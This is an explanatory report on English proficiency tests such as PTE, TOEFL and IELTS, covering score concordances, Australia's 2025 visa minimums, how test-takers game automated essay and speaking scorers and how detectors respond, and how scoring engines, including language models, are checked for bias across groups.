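When the correlation between two tests is weaker, the table can be accurate for the group and still be wrong for many individuals. Isaacs and colleagues cite Duolingo's figure of 0.65 for the correlation between its test and IELTS. If the pass mark is one standard deviation above the average on both tests and scores follow a bell curve, only about 32% of people who score exactly the pass mark on Duolingo would reach the equivalent IELTS score. Two versions of the same test with a correlation of 0.90 would give about 41%, so some of the mismatch is ordinary measurement error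 and the rest comes from differences between the tests.

A concordance also relies on the other test as its standard. If IELTS 7 is too low for a law degree, the equivalent PTE score will be too low as well. The relationship between the two tests' scores may differ between nationalities, or change as people learn how to prepare for a test. Hughes and Clesham themselves describe any concordance as approximate and advise institutions to use other evidence too, such as examples of answers at each score.

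### Australia's revised minimum scores

Australia applies such a table in its visa rules. For many visas, applicants prove one of four levels of English by reaching a minimum score in each skill. Until August 2025, the PTE minimum at each level was the same for all four skills. The Australian Government's *Migration (Specification of Language Tests, Test Scores and Passports) Instrument 2025* (2025) set a separate minimum for each skill for tests taken from 7 August 2025. The change from the old minimum is in brackets.

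| Level | IELTS, each skill | Old PTE, each skill | New PTE Listening | New PTE Reading | New PTE Writing | New PTE Speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational | 5 | 36 | 33 (−3) | 36 (0) | 29 (−7) | 24 (−12) |
| Competent | 6 | 50 | 47 (−3) | 48 (−2) | 51 (+1) | 54 (+4) |
| Proficient | 7 | 65 | 58 (−7) | 59 (−6) | 69 (+4) | 76 (+11) |
| Superior | 8 | 79 | 69 (−10) | 70 (−9) | 85 (+6) | 88 (+9) |

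The listening requirements became easier at every level, and the reading requirements became easier at all but the lowest. The writing and speaking requirements became easier at the lowest level and harder at the other three. The IELTS minimums stayed the same.

The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) says that the new scores follow from a selection process for English tests that began in July 2022, and that test providers confirmed the scores were accurate. It does not explain the differences between skills.

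The new PTE minimums almost certainly come from Pearson's concordance. All 16 equal the lowest score that Hughes and Clesham match to IELTS 5, 6, 7 or 8 in that skill. During the selection process, the Department of Home Affairs had told test providers to follow its guidelines for concordance studies. According to Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic*, the department decides independently, based on research data that Pearson shares with it. So the government appears to have set the minimums for a commercial test from Pearson's own table, although the speaking minimums made the test harder to use for the higher levels.

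Pearson's earlier studies published equivalents only for overall scores, and an equivalent that is right overall can be wrong for every skill. In the new table, a PTE score of 65 corresponds to IELTS 6 in Speaking but 7.5 in Listening. If the same was true of the previous version of PTE, PTE applicants could reach the Proficient level with weaker speaking than IELTS applicants needed, but had to have stronger listening. This is uncertain because Pearson changed the test and its scoring in August 2025, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Proficient English* warns that the old and new tests and scores are different.

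Hughes and Clesham attribute the differences between skills to IELTS, where few people get the highest bands in speaking and writing. The new rules offer some support for this, because the minimums for Cambridge's C1 Advanced test, whose speaking section human examiners mark, moved in the same direction as PTE's. For Proficient English, they went from 185 in every skill to 175 in listening, 179 in reading, 193 in writing and 194 in speaking. But a concordance would show the same pattern if PTE's engine gave high speaking marks too easily, so the table can't rule out that this contributed.

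The change matters most to people with uneven skills. Someone with 65 in every PTE skill used to count as Proficient and now counts only as Competent. Someone with 58 in listening, 59 in reading, 69 in writing and 76 in speaking has moved from Competent to Proficient. Pearson says almost 90% of the people in its study would stay in the same category or move up under the new rules, so more than 10% would drop. Results from before 7 August 2025 still count under the old minimums for up to three years, depending on the visa, so for now two applicants with identical PTE scores can be placed at different levels.

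The new minimums are also more precise than the test scores. Pearson puts the SEM for PTE Speaking at 5.75 points. An applicant who averages 70 over many sittings, which corresponds to IELTS 6.5, would therefore reach the required 76 about one time in seven, and an applicant who averages 82 would miss it just as often. At the Superior level, IELTS 8 in speaking corresponds to a PTE score of 88 or 89, a range much narrower than the SEM.

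## Testing whether scores can rise without better English

Australia's visa rules treat someone who scores 76 in PTE Speaking as a better English speaker than someone who scores 70. This is wrong if people can get from 70 to 76 without improving their English. Close agreement between a scoring engine and human raters doesn't rule that out, because developers usually measure that agreement on ordinary answers.

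Gaming a test means raising a score in ways unrelated to the ability the test measures. Someone who games an English test sits it in person but gives answers that show little of their English. Cheating breaks the rules, for example by sending someone else to sit the test. Ordinary preparation differs from both, because practising on sample questions helps people show the English they have, and learning vocabulary improves it.

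In their paper on test integrity, Hughes and Clesham treat gaming as a matter of degree. Good essays contain stock phrases such as "in conclusion", and some people start from memorised phrases but then write a genuine answer.

Many people who try to game a test do not mean to deceive anyone. Coaches have told PTE candidates to imitate a British accent, speak unnaturally fast or fill every second of the recording. Hughes and Clesham attribute this advice to mistaken beliefs about the scoring engine and do not report whether it works. A trick's popularity is therefore weak evidence against a test. Better evidence comes from experiments that compare the engine's score for a gamed answer with the score human raters give it.

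### Experts try to fool e-rater

ETS has used its essay engine, e-rater, on TOEFL and on the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school. Before ETS adopted e-rater for the GRE, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (*Stumping E-Rater*, 2001) invited students, linguistics professors and writing specialists to fool it. They told the writers how e-rater worked and which cue words it looked for. For each question, the writers tried to produce one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Two trained raters, who did not know what each writer intended, set the deserved score.

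*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that the 27 writers produced 63 essays. Thirty were designed to score too high, and e-rater scored 26 of them above the human average. Of those 26, eight were at least two points above it on a six-point scale, and six were only half a point above it. Another 24 essays were designed to score too low, and e-rater scored 10 of them below the human average.

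On these essays, the two human raters' scores correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. E-rater came within one point of a rater 65% of the time. In a related study of essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, who were not trying to fool it, it did so 93% of the time. An engine that agrees well with human raters on ordinary essays can therefore agree poorly with them when writers know what it measures.

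The result slightly exaggerates the writers' skill at fooling e-rater. At the time, e-rater tended to give middling scores, so a deliberately weak essay could score too high without any trick. This tendency can't explain the most successful strategy, which was to repeat the same paragraphs several times.

ETS responded by adding filters, called advisories, to detect repetition and essays with little connection to the question. On high-stakes tests, flagged essays typically go to a human rater. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some advisories were more consistent than others at identifying answers that e-rater was likely to score differently from people.

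### Nonsense that scored well

In 2014 Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and three undergraduates wrote a program called the BABEL Generator. It takes one to three keywords and assembles long, rare words into sentences that look grammatical but mean nothing. Given the keywords "snow" and "holidays", it produced the question "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?"

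In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) describes paying to submit such essays to an ETS practice website, where e-rater scored them without a human rater. Of 38 essays, 16 received the top score of 6, 18 received 5 and four received 4. Perelman lists the results on a web page called *BABEL Generator*, and they show a clear pattern when sorted by length.

| Length of nonsense essay | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
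|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 621–896 words | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 910–998 words | 0 | 11 | 15 |

The essays were meaningless, so these scores could not have depended on their meaning. However, nobody can run the program during a real test, and on the real GRE a person also read every essay. By 2014 ETS used e-rater only to check the human score. If the two scores differed, a second person read the essay, and e-rater's score never counted towards the result. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about PTE, because Pearson had refused Perelman access to its engine in 2012.

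ETS built a detector for BABEL essays, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018). Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated more than 100,000 of these essays for 100 questions from the GRE and other tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them scores of 4 or 5, and none triggered an existing filter. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still far too high.

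They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to separate BABEL essays from real ones using e-rater's own features. It sorted all 41,260 test essays correctly. This was easy because BABEL essays use such rare words that their vocabulary measurements did not overlap with those of real essays. In the more important check, the classifier flagged fewer than 100 of about 435,000 real essays. Human raters had given all but one of those the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

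Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can bring BABEL to a test. The detector wouldn't flag students who pad their essays or use memorised rare words. Cahill and colleagues write that an essay with only some nonsense would be harder to identify. Their detector therefore shows that ETS can recognise BABEL's output, but not that e-rater can recognise an essay that makes no sense.

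It is less clear how much real students could gain. A 2014 ETS experiment by Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores did not change. Perelman correctly objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The experiment doesn't show what heavier use of such words would do.

Memorised text is a more realistic threat than nonsense. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) examined why e-rater scored some groups' GRE essays higher than people did. According to a passage from the report reproduced in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, ETS trains raters to treat memorised "shell text" neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. E-rater was not trained to do this and may have scored such text too highly.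 ETS researchers also found that e-rater overvalued long essays and was too lenient on grammar, so memorised text may explain only part of the gap.

The effect on applicants depended on how ETS combined the scores. TOEFL used to average e-rater's score with a human one, and added a second human score only if the two differed by at least 1.5 points out of 5. TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes* estimates that memorised text in one of the two essays could add at most roughly 2.25 points to the old 30-point Writing score without triggering that review. E-rater would score the essay almost 1.5 points too high, and averaging would reduce the gain to about 0.75. The 2026 TOEFL usually uses only the engine's score, so averaging no longer halves such an error. The tasks and the engine have also changed, so the size of any remaining error is unknown.

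### Templates and the first PTE detector

Hughes and Clesham call memorised scripts by far the most common way people try to game PTE. A typical essay template opens with a grand remark about modern life and leaves gaps for the topic. Speaking templates are cruder. One for describing an image repeats sentences beginning "I can see", and some people decide which colours and numbers to mention before they have seen the image. Hughes and Clesham note that these descriptions do not score particularly well.

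Since PTE's launch in 2009, Pearson's engine has given zero to answers that are off topic, unintelligible or of the wrong length. This stopped basic templates, but later templates were vague enough to seem relevant to almost any question, even to human raters. In 2022 Pearson added a gaming detector for the essay and two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. It gives each answer a gaming score from 0 to 1, and the engine gives zero to any answer whose gaming score is above a threshold.

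*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for PTE essays. The researchers, who worked at Pearson, collected templates and split them into shorter passages, because people mix pieces from several templates. The software looks for close matches between an essay and these passages, and between the essay and the question, then counts the words that match neither. If 200 words of a 250-word essay match known templates and 20 come from the question, only 30 words, or 12%, count as the writer's own. A statistical model trained on human-labelled essays uses these counts to estimate how likely it is that an essay relies heavily on templates.

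Pearson's researchers have published three checks against human judgements.

| Check | Answers | Flagged by the detector but not by people | Flagged by people but not by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samant and colleagues, essays | 106 | 0 of 51 | 23 of 55 |
| Hughes and Clesham, essays | 2,000, with two raters agreeing on 1,530 | 16 | Not reported |
| Hughes and Clesham, speaking | 1,000, with two raters agreeing on 823 | 0 | Not reported |

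The detector rarely flags honest answers, and avoiding such errors was Pearson's priority. An honest test-taker who is wrongly flagged loses all the marks for that answer, whereas a missed template lets through one undeserved score. The larger samples support the claim that false flags are rare, but the 106 essays alone couldn't establish it, because a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of honest essays could easily flag none out of 51.

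Pearson went further and concluded that even the 16 flagged essays had not been flagged by mistake, because a review found a lot of template text in them. But Pearson's raters have to apply two criteria, that much of the answer comes from memory and that the rest doesn't adequately address the question. Two raters had independently cleared each of these essays, and Hughes and Clesham don't say whether the review applied the second criterion.

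The detector misses more than it wrongly flags. In the first check it caught 32 of the 55 heavily templated essays, or 58%. Some of the missed essays used templates that were not on its list, and in others the raters were stricter than the model. Hughes and Clesham counted only wrongly flagged answers, so their larger samples can't be used to estimate how many it misses. They also left out the answers on which the two raters disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

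The raters' disagreement limits any such check. In another exercise, two people labelled each of 4,000 PTE essay answers as templated or not, and agreed on 77%. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45. Raters tend to give the writer the benefit of the doubt when they first see a template, and recognise it only after reading nearly the same words several times. Both raters marked about 60% of the answers as templated, but Samant and colleagues don't say how they chose the answers, so this figure can't show how common templates are.

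The detector also went out of date, and the share of answers it flagged fell steadily after its release. Samant and colleagues suspected that people had switched to new templates, and found evidence of this in recent answers and on social media. Each update raised the detection rate, which then fell again as advice spread online. The researchers withheld the percentages and dates as proprietary.

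Pearson finds new templates by searching the web and looking for repeated wording across many test answers. Neither method would easily find a template that only one person uses. TOEFL Resources, whose author teaches test preparation, reports that some students pay high fees for personal templates that their coaches never publish or reuse. Large language models could make such templates much cheaper.

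### People return to the marking

Until 2024, people scored PTE answers only when the engine found something abnormal, according to TOEFL Resources. That year Pearson had people score the content of every answer to the two speaking tasks that have a gaming detector. These raters see a software label of significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming, which can help those who haven't seen a template before. But if the template isn't on the software's list, the label may wrongly reassure them.

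Hughes and Clesham tested the change by comparing the speaking scores of 998 people in a field test with and without the human marking. The scores correlated at 0.95, which they took to mean that honest test-takers would see no difference. But the raters could not see the labels, so the trial did not test the procedure Pearson later used. The correlation also doesn't show whether average scores fell, or how much they fell for people who relied on templates. People in a field test may also have had less reason to use templates.

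Pearson (2025) then announced further scoring changes from 7 August 2025, partly to better detect copied or unoriginal answers. Double marking of content, with a second person settling disagreements, now covers seven task types: the essay, written summaries of a text and of a recording, the two original speaking tasks, and two new tasks in which people summarise a group discussion or respond to a situation.

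This makes it much harder to get marks for an answer with no real content. It does less to address answers that mix real content with memorised sentences, because the engine alone still scores pronunciation and fluency in the speaking tasks. A test-taker who has rehearsed an opening and a closing sentence may say them more smoothly than anything they make up on the spot.

### A weakness fixed, or scores inflated?

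Pearson presents this history as a weakness it found and fixed. It spent more than five years studying templates before it released a detector, has kept the detector up to date, and has brought in people where software was not enough. Samant and colleagues also report that online videos now warn test-takers that a template alone won't earn a high score and that they have to address the question in correct English. If test-takers follow this advice, the detector has improved how they prepare as well as how Pearson scores them.

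The same history also implies that some earlier scores were too high. Each update that raised the detection rate caught templates the previous version had missed, but people who had used them already had their results. If one essay in ten relied heavily on a template, a detector that caught 58% of them would miss about four essays in every 100. There was no such detector before 2022.

So the two readings are compatible, but the size of the inflation remains unknown. It may be small, since templates affect only some tasks and many templates don't score well. To estimate it, an outsider would first need the withheld detection rates. The question matters in Australia, where older PTE results still count for some visas.

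Pearson could measure the inflation with data it already has. It could check a random sample of answers from before 2022 and from between later updates against its current template list, then have people who know the templates but not the original scores mark the content again. This would show how much overall scores changed and how many people dropped below common pass marks.

A second test is to compare marks before and after each update. If templates had been raising scores, average essay marks should fall just after an update, while marks for multiple-choice reading, which templates can't help with, should stay level. Universities could also compare students who entered with the same PTE score before and after the changes. If earlier scores were inflated, the earlier group should have weaker English on average, though small samples and changes in who applied could hide the difference.

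### Coaching and repeated attempts

Coaching studies examine how much preparation raises scores, often by following people who take a test more than once. Pearson funded a 2020 study of this kind by Knoch and colleagues. Hughes and Clesham quote its conclusion that demanding language requirements for permanent residency in Australia encourage people to use any strategy they believe in, "regardless of the benefits for language learning". This is good evidence about motives, but Hughes and Clesham don't say how much the participants' scores rose.

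Gains between attempts are hard to interpret because they can come from better English, familiarity with the test, gaming or luck. Luck alone can have a sizeable effect. PTE Speaking has a standard error of measurement of 5.75 points. If its errors follow a bell curve and are independent from one sitting to the next, a person whose English does not change can expect their best score to be about 3 points above their long-run average after two attempts, about 5 points above it after three, and nearly 7 after five. An applicant who averages 70 would have about a one-in-seven chance of reaching 76 in a single sitting, and about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in five.

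People are also more likely to retake a test after an unlucky result, so their next score tends to be higher even if they do nothing in between. A coach whose method has no effect could therefore truthfully report large gains among students who retake the test.

A better study would randomly assign learners to equal hours of template coaching or ordinary English lessons. Both groups would then take PTE and a live interview, with interviews scored by people who did not know which group each learner was in. If the coached group did better relative to the other group on PTE than in the interview, the extra PTE gain would probably come from gaming the test.

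### Can length or polish sway language models?

An engine built on a large language model can respond to an answer's content, so it might be harder to fool with padding or rare words. Studies from 2026 give this idea some support, but none of them tested an engine from one of the four English tests or used answers from people trying to game a score.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system made by their employer, Acuity Insights. It scores short written answers about how to handle workplace and study situations, such as a dispute between the leaders of a group project. Language models judge whether an answer shows particular skills, and a simpler statistical model turns those judgements into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan added irrelevant or formulaic text to 545 answers and rescored them.

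| Text added | Average length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 words | 3.11 |
| The whole answer again | 107 words | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 62 words | 3.09 |
| A summary of the situation | 96 words | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 words | 3.28 |

Extra length did not raise scores, and repeating the answer lowered them. In an earlier study of an engine built on an older type of neural network, repetition had raised scores by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale. The stock sentence, the closest thing to a template in Walsh and Ivan's study, raised the average score by 0.17. That is a small effect from a single sentence, and they did not test longer memorised passages.

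Misspellings also hardly changed the system's scores until random edits had altered more than 30% of the characters. Acuity intended this, because its test is not supposed to measure writing. Such insensitivity to spelling would be a serious fault in an English test, so the system's resistance to other tricks may not carry over to an engine that has to judge language.

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested five freely available language models on essays from three collections, including work by learners of English, without training them on rated examples. The models generally scored too low, and were especially harsh on grammar and conventions such as spelling. Kucia and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-scored essays to estimate and correct the average error. That would fix the average, but memorised text usually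 contains few mistakes, so harsh grammar scoring could still favour people who use it.

Larger models asked to compare answers have favoured longer ones, but length can also lower the score a model gives. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) found that small models tended to score long school essays lower than human raters did, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method. The human scores rose strongly with length, and a formula that used only length reached a QWK of 0.52, better than any of the small models. Training the models on human scores could improve agreement, but it might also teach them to reward length, the weakness BABEL exploited.

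## Checking that groups of test-takers are treated alike

An engine that rewards length helps people who pad their essays and groups whose schools taught them to write at length, and it may mark down groups that write concisely. Agreement figures for all test-takers together can hide this, because scores that are too high for one group and too low for another cancel out in the average. Developers therefore need to compare the engine with human raters separately for each group, most often by first language, country and gender.

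### Different averages and biased scores

Groups of test-takers can score very differently. ETS has released 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) reports that human raters placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the highest of three bands, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers' essays.

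That gap may well reflect a real difference in English ability, since German is much closer to English than Japanese is. The test would be biased only if equally able people got different scores because of their group. A biased test could also produce equal averages by marking down the stronger group.

Manna and colleagues blur this distinction in their plan for validating the new TOEFL. They list a finding that scores do not differ between groups of test-takers as possible evidence that the scores are free from bias. Taken literally, this would make the difference between the German and Japanese averages a bias, regardless of how well each group writes. When groups differ in ability, a test can't give them equal average scores and also give equally able people the same score. Researchers normally want equally able people to get the same score, so they need some measure of ability to compare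 people by. The main tests for bias use different measures.

### Comparing the engine with people, group by group

The simplest check is to calculate the standardised mean difference (SMD) between engine and human scores separately for each group. Williamson and colleagues recommend a limit of 0.15 for all test-takers together and 0.10 for each group.

Suppose two groups of equal size have human ratings with the same mean and spread, but the engine scores group A 0.15 standard deviations too high and group B 0.15 too low. The overall SMD is zero, and a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings would fall only to 0.85. A report that gave only overall figures would make the engine look excellent and miss the difference between the groups.

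The table shows outcomes for applicants if the pass mark is the average score, scores follow a bell curve and their reliability is 0.90. The first figure in each pair is group A's pass rate.

| Who | No bias | Scores 0.10 too high and too low | Scores 0.15 too high and too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each group | 50% and 50% | 54% and 46% | 56% and 44% |
| Only people whose ability is exactly at the pass mark | 50% and 50% | 62% and 38% | 68% and 32% |

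People near the pass mark are affected much more because small differences can decide their results. The middle column also shows that the 0.10 limit is a warning level and does not guarantee fairness. Two groups could both meet it while equally able people at the pass mark had a 62% chance of passing in one group and 38% in the other.

An SMD for each group can also mislead when the groups differ in ability, because engines tend to pull scores towards the middle. If an engine moved every score 15% of the way to the overall average, a group one standard deviation above that average would score 0.15 standard deviations too low and break the limit, even though the engine applied the same rule to everyone. A group one standard deviation below the average would gain 0.15, which could hide a real bias of 0.15 against it.

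Comparing people at the same level of proficiency avoids this. A researcher takes only essays that human raters scored at 3, for instance, and asks whether the engine's average for them differs between groups, then repeats this at every other score. For the French TCF exam, Wilkens and colleagues used three such measures, which Loukina and others had proposed in 2019:

- **Overall score accuracy:** whether the engine's squared errors are as large for one group as for another.
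- **Overall score difference:** whether the engine scores one group higher or lower, compared with its human ratings.
- **Conditional score difference:** whether that gap remains among people with the same human rating.

### Using the rest of the test as the measure

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that equally proficient people from different groups perform differently on the same question. The name comes from tests made up of many questions, or items. A researcher can look for DIF in speaking by using the sections that no one has to judge by ear.

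Kwako (2023), in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, did this for an English test that seven American states give to schoolchildren. He estimated each pupil's proficiency from reading, listening and writing, and sorted pupils into ten levels. Leaving out speaking matters, because a biased speaking score would otherwise distort the measure of ability. The calculation then has three steps:

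1. At each level, subtract the comparison group's average speaking score from the average of the group being checked.
2. Average these differences, weighting each level by the share of the checked group that it contains.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose 60% of a group is at a lower level, where its speaking average is 2.6 and the comparison group's is 2.9. The other 40% is at a higher level, where the averages are 3.8 and 4.0, respectively. The weighted difference is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.26, which is the effect size if the standard deviation is 1. By a convention that ETS also uses, an effect below 0.17 in size is weak, 0.17 to 0.25 is moderate, and 0.25 or more is strong.

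DIF is a reason to investigate but does not prove bias. People who learned English mostly from books may read much better than they speak, and a speaking score that is low for their reading level would then be correct. People who picked up English at work may speak much better than they read, and a speaking score that is high for their reading level would then be correct. A human rating measures speaking more directly than a reading score does, but it also reflects the rater's prejudices.

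### E-rater and human raters

ETS researchers Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared scores from the essay-scoring engine e-rater with human ratings on TOEFL and the GRE, by gender, ethnicity and country. The two agreed closely for most groups, but e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China higher than human raters did, and those by African American test-takers lower. The gaps were big enough that ETS limited their effect on reported scores, for example by using e-rater only to check the human score on the GRE.

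Ramineni and Williamson looked for the causes in 2018, using statistics and a fresh human review of GRE essays. They pointed to memorised text that e-rater failed to discount, and to a difference in scoring method. Human raters appeared to apply conditional rules. A rater might give no more than 3 out of 6 to an essay with no developed argument, however good its grammar. E-rater added up weighted features, so long and well-formed sentences could make up for a missing argument. Such an engine would favour any group whose preparation emphasised length and polish, and disadvantage writers who argued well but made mistakes.

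Neither study directly tests the engines in use today, since ETS has changed both the tasks and the engines. But the explanation matters because ETS still trains its engines to map features to human scores. An engine's errors could also harm a group more than before, since TOEFL answers usually no longer get a human score as well.

### What the test companies report now

ETS (2024) says that it reviews its scoring engines for fairness and bias while building them and sends the results to an advisory committee. Manna and colleagues write that the engines for the 2026 TOEFL did not unfairly disadvantage major first-language groups in field-test data.

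The manual's evidence for this is Lu (2025), an internal ETS memo that is not public, and the manual gives no figures from it. A university can't find out which languages Lu compared, how many people spoke each one, or how large a gap would have counted as unfair. The statement also covers only major groups with enough people in the sample. It is reassuring that ETS ran the analysis, and it would have had good reason to fix any large problem before launch. Still, readers have to take ETS's word for the claim, which could be true even if every group's SMD were just under 0.10.

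ETS gives more detail about gender, again from an internal memo. It checked 1,454 tasks for DIF between men and women and flagged 21.

| Section | Tasks checked | Tasks flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 624 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Listening | 593 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Writing | 48 | 1 | 2.1% |
| Speaking | 189 | 10 | 5.3% |

Test developers reviewed the flagged tasks and concluded that their content was not biased. However, the analysis flagged speaking tasks over six times as often as reading tasks, and a content review would miss the cause if it lay in the marking. Manna and colleagues don't say whether people or an engine scored the speaking tasks, or which gender did better. With so few flagged tasks, some of the difference in flagging rates could also be chance.

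Duolingo tests its questions for DIF by gender, nationality, age and other characteristics. According to Naismith and colleagues, its researchers look at each characteristic both by itself and with the others held constant. Holding the others constant helps avoid false alarms. If most test-takers from one country were young, for example, a question that was hard for young people would otherwise seem biased against that country. Experts review flagged questions. They keep those that are fair and relevant to English ability, and revise or retire those with large effects and no good explanation. Another system tracks scores for major groups, and staff review it weekly.

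The manual doesn't report how many questions Duolingo has flagged or removed. More importantly, these checks mainly concern questions, and an answer to a fair question can still be marked unfairly. Duolingo's researchers have also compared scores from a pronunciation engine across genders and language families, but the manual reports agreement between engines and human raters only for all test-takers combined.

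The French study by Wilkens and colleagues is an example of fuller reporting. They compared eight engines by gender, task and the language people used most in daily life. Across 27,683 essays, they found no bias on any of the three measures and no substantial difference between versions of the exam, such as those for Canadian immigration and French citizenship. Among the 791 essays on which the two raters had disagreed by two levels, however, daily language explained up to 20% of the variation in one engine's errors, 15% of the gap between engine and human scores for another, and 11% of the gap at equal human ratings.

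Those essays make up only 3% of the total, and no bias appeared in the smaller set of essays rated by at least nine people each. The apparent bias may therefore come more from noisy human ratings than from the engines. Still, the result shows that an average can hide a problem among the essays that are hardest to mark. Essays came from speakers of 164 languages, but the sampling grouped all except the seven most common as "other", so the study provides little evidence about any one language in that group.

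### A language model and eleven first languages

The most detailed public evidence on writing comes from a language model that no test company uses. Gayed had Gemma 3, a freely available model from Google, score all 12,100 essays in the ETS collection. The model had been trained further on 480 scored TOEFL essays, but none of the collection's eight essay questions had appeared in its training.

The model did reasonably well overall, putting 78% of essays in the same band as the human raters, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. Nearly all its mistakes were off by one band. But within each band, it gave speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian higher average scores than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On the five-point scale, the gap was 0.33 for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones.

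The offset in the table is how many standard deviations the model scored each group's essays above or below other essays that human raters placed in the same band.

| First language | Essays that people rated high | Offset in the model's scores | Share of those high essays that the model also rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 | 86% |
| French | 42% | +0.32 | 79% |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 | 80% |
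| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 | 75% |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 | 74% |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 | 71% |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 | 69% |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 | 57% |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 | 59% |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 | 52% |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 | 58% |

The last column shows how this could affect applicants. When human raters put an essay in the high band, the model moved it down 48% of the time if the writer was a Japanese speaker and 14% of the time if the writer was a German speaker.

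The same tendency appeared in the low band, where the model raised 51% of essays by speakers of the four European languages to medium, but only 34% of those by East Asian writers. As a result, it was more accurate for East Asian writers than for the European-language speakers in the low band and less accurate for them in the high band. Comparing only overall accuracy would have missed this pattern, since the model agreed with the raters on 79% of Japanese speakers' essays and 76% of German speakers'.

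QWK would also have been misleading. It was lowest for German speakers, at 0.53, largely because so few of their essays were in the low band.

The offset could be bias, or it could reflect real differences in quality that the three broad bands hide. The public data don't show whether a medium essay scored 2.5 or 3.5, so Gayed concludes that they can't separate these explanations. However, the offsets correlate at 0.94 with the share of essays that people rated high, so the groups that the model scored higher within a band tended to do better overall. Real differences would produce this pattern, because a stronger group should have more writers near the top of each band.

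A rough calculation suggests that real differences between the groups could account for roughly half of the offset, and probably not all of it, especially since the model also squeezed scores towards the middle. If scores in each regional group follow a bell curve, the share of essays in each band implies that the European writers averaged about half a point more than the East Asian writers overall, and about 0.09 more within the medium band. Error in the human ratings adds to this gap, because a group with a higher average contains more good writers whom raters placed a band too low by chance. If the reliability of the ratings was 0.85, the expected gap in the medium band rises to about 0.15, compared with the 0.33 that the model showed. The same method gives about 0.09 of the 0.21 in the low band and 0.21 of the 0.30 in the high band.

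The remaining difference, about 0.1 to 0.2 of a point, may be bias. Gayed ruled out the number of training essays from each group as a cause. The 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored Korean speakers too low and Spanish speakers too high. Chinese speakers wrote more of the training essays than any other group and were also scored too low. In an earlier study, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) trained a version of GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection. It scored German speakers 0.29 standard deviations higher than human raters did, the largest gap among the four groups they compared. Two unrelated models erring in the same direction suggests that they respond to something in the writing, such as typical mistakes or ways of organising an argument.

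E-rater scored test-takers from China too high on the GRE, while Gemma scored Chinese speakers relatively low on TOEFL. The tests and test-takers differed, but the contrast shows why a company can't assume that a new engine will have the same biases as an old one, or that a correction for the old engine will still help.

### Accents and speech recognition

Speech recognition can also introduce bias, because an engine can only score the words it recognises. Researchers measure recognition with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software added, missed or replaced, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. If a speaker says ten words and the software adds one, misses one and replaces two, the error rate is 40%.

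Kwako transcribed 6.7 hours of speech by 1,000 pupils and compared his transcripts with those from Amazon's speech recogniser, adjusting for the pupils' level of English. The recogniser's average error rate was 16.5% for pupils in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18). It was about 26% for Vietnamese speakers and 9% for Arabic speakers, the only two of ten language groups that differed significantly from the average. Recognisers from Microsoft and Google also made more errors with Vietnamese speakers. Male and female pupils in these grades had almost identical error rates. Some earlier studies found more errors for women, some found more for men and some found no difference.

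An accent can fairly lower a pronunciation mark if it makes someone hard to understand, but not if people understand the speaker easily and only the speech recognition software gets the words wrong. The software's error rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A better check would compare recognition errors between speakers with different accents whom a varied group of listeners found equally easy to understand.

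Kwako then tested whether these errors affected scores. He trained the language model BERT on transcripts and human ratings of speaking answers by 15,000 pupils. In grades 9 to 12, the human ratings already showed moderate DIF by first language, averaging 0.196 standard deviations across nine groups compared with Spanish speakers. The model increased this average to about 0.22. He found that the transcription errors did not lower the speaking scores of the groups they affected.

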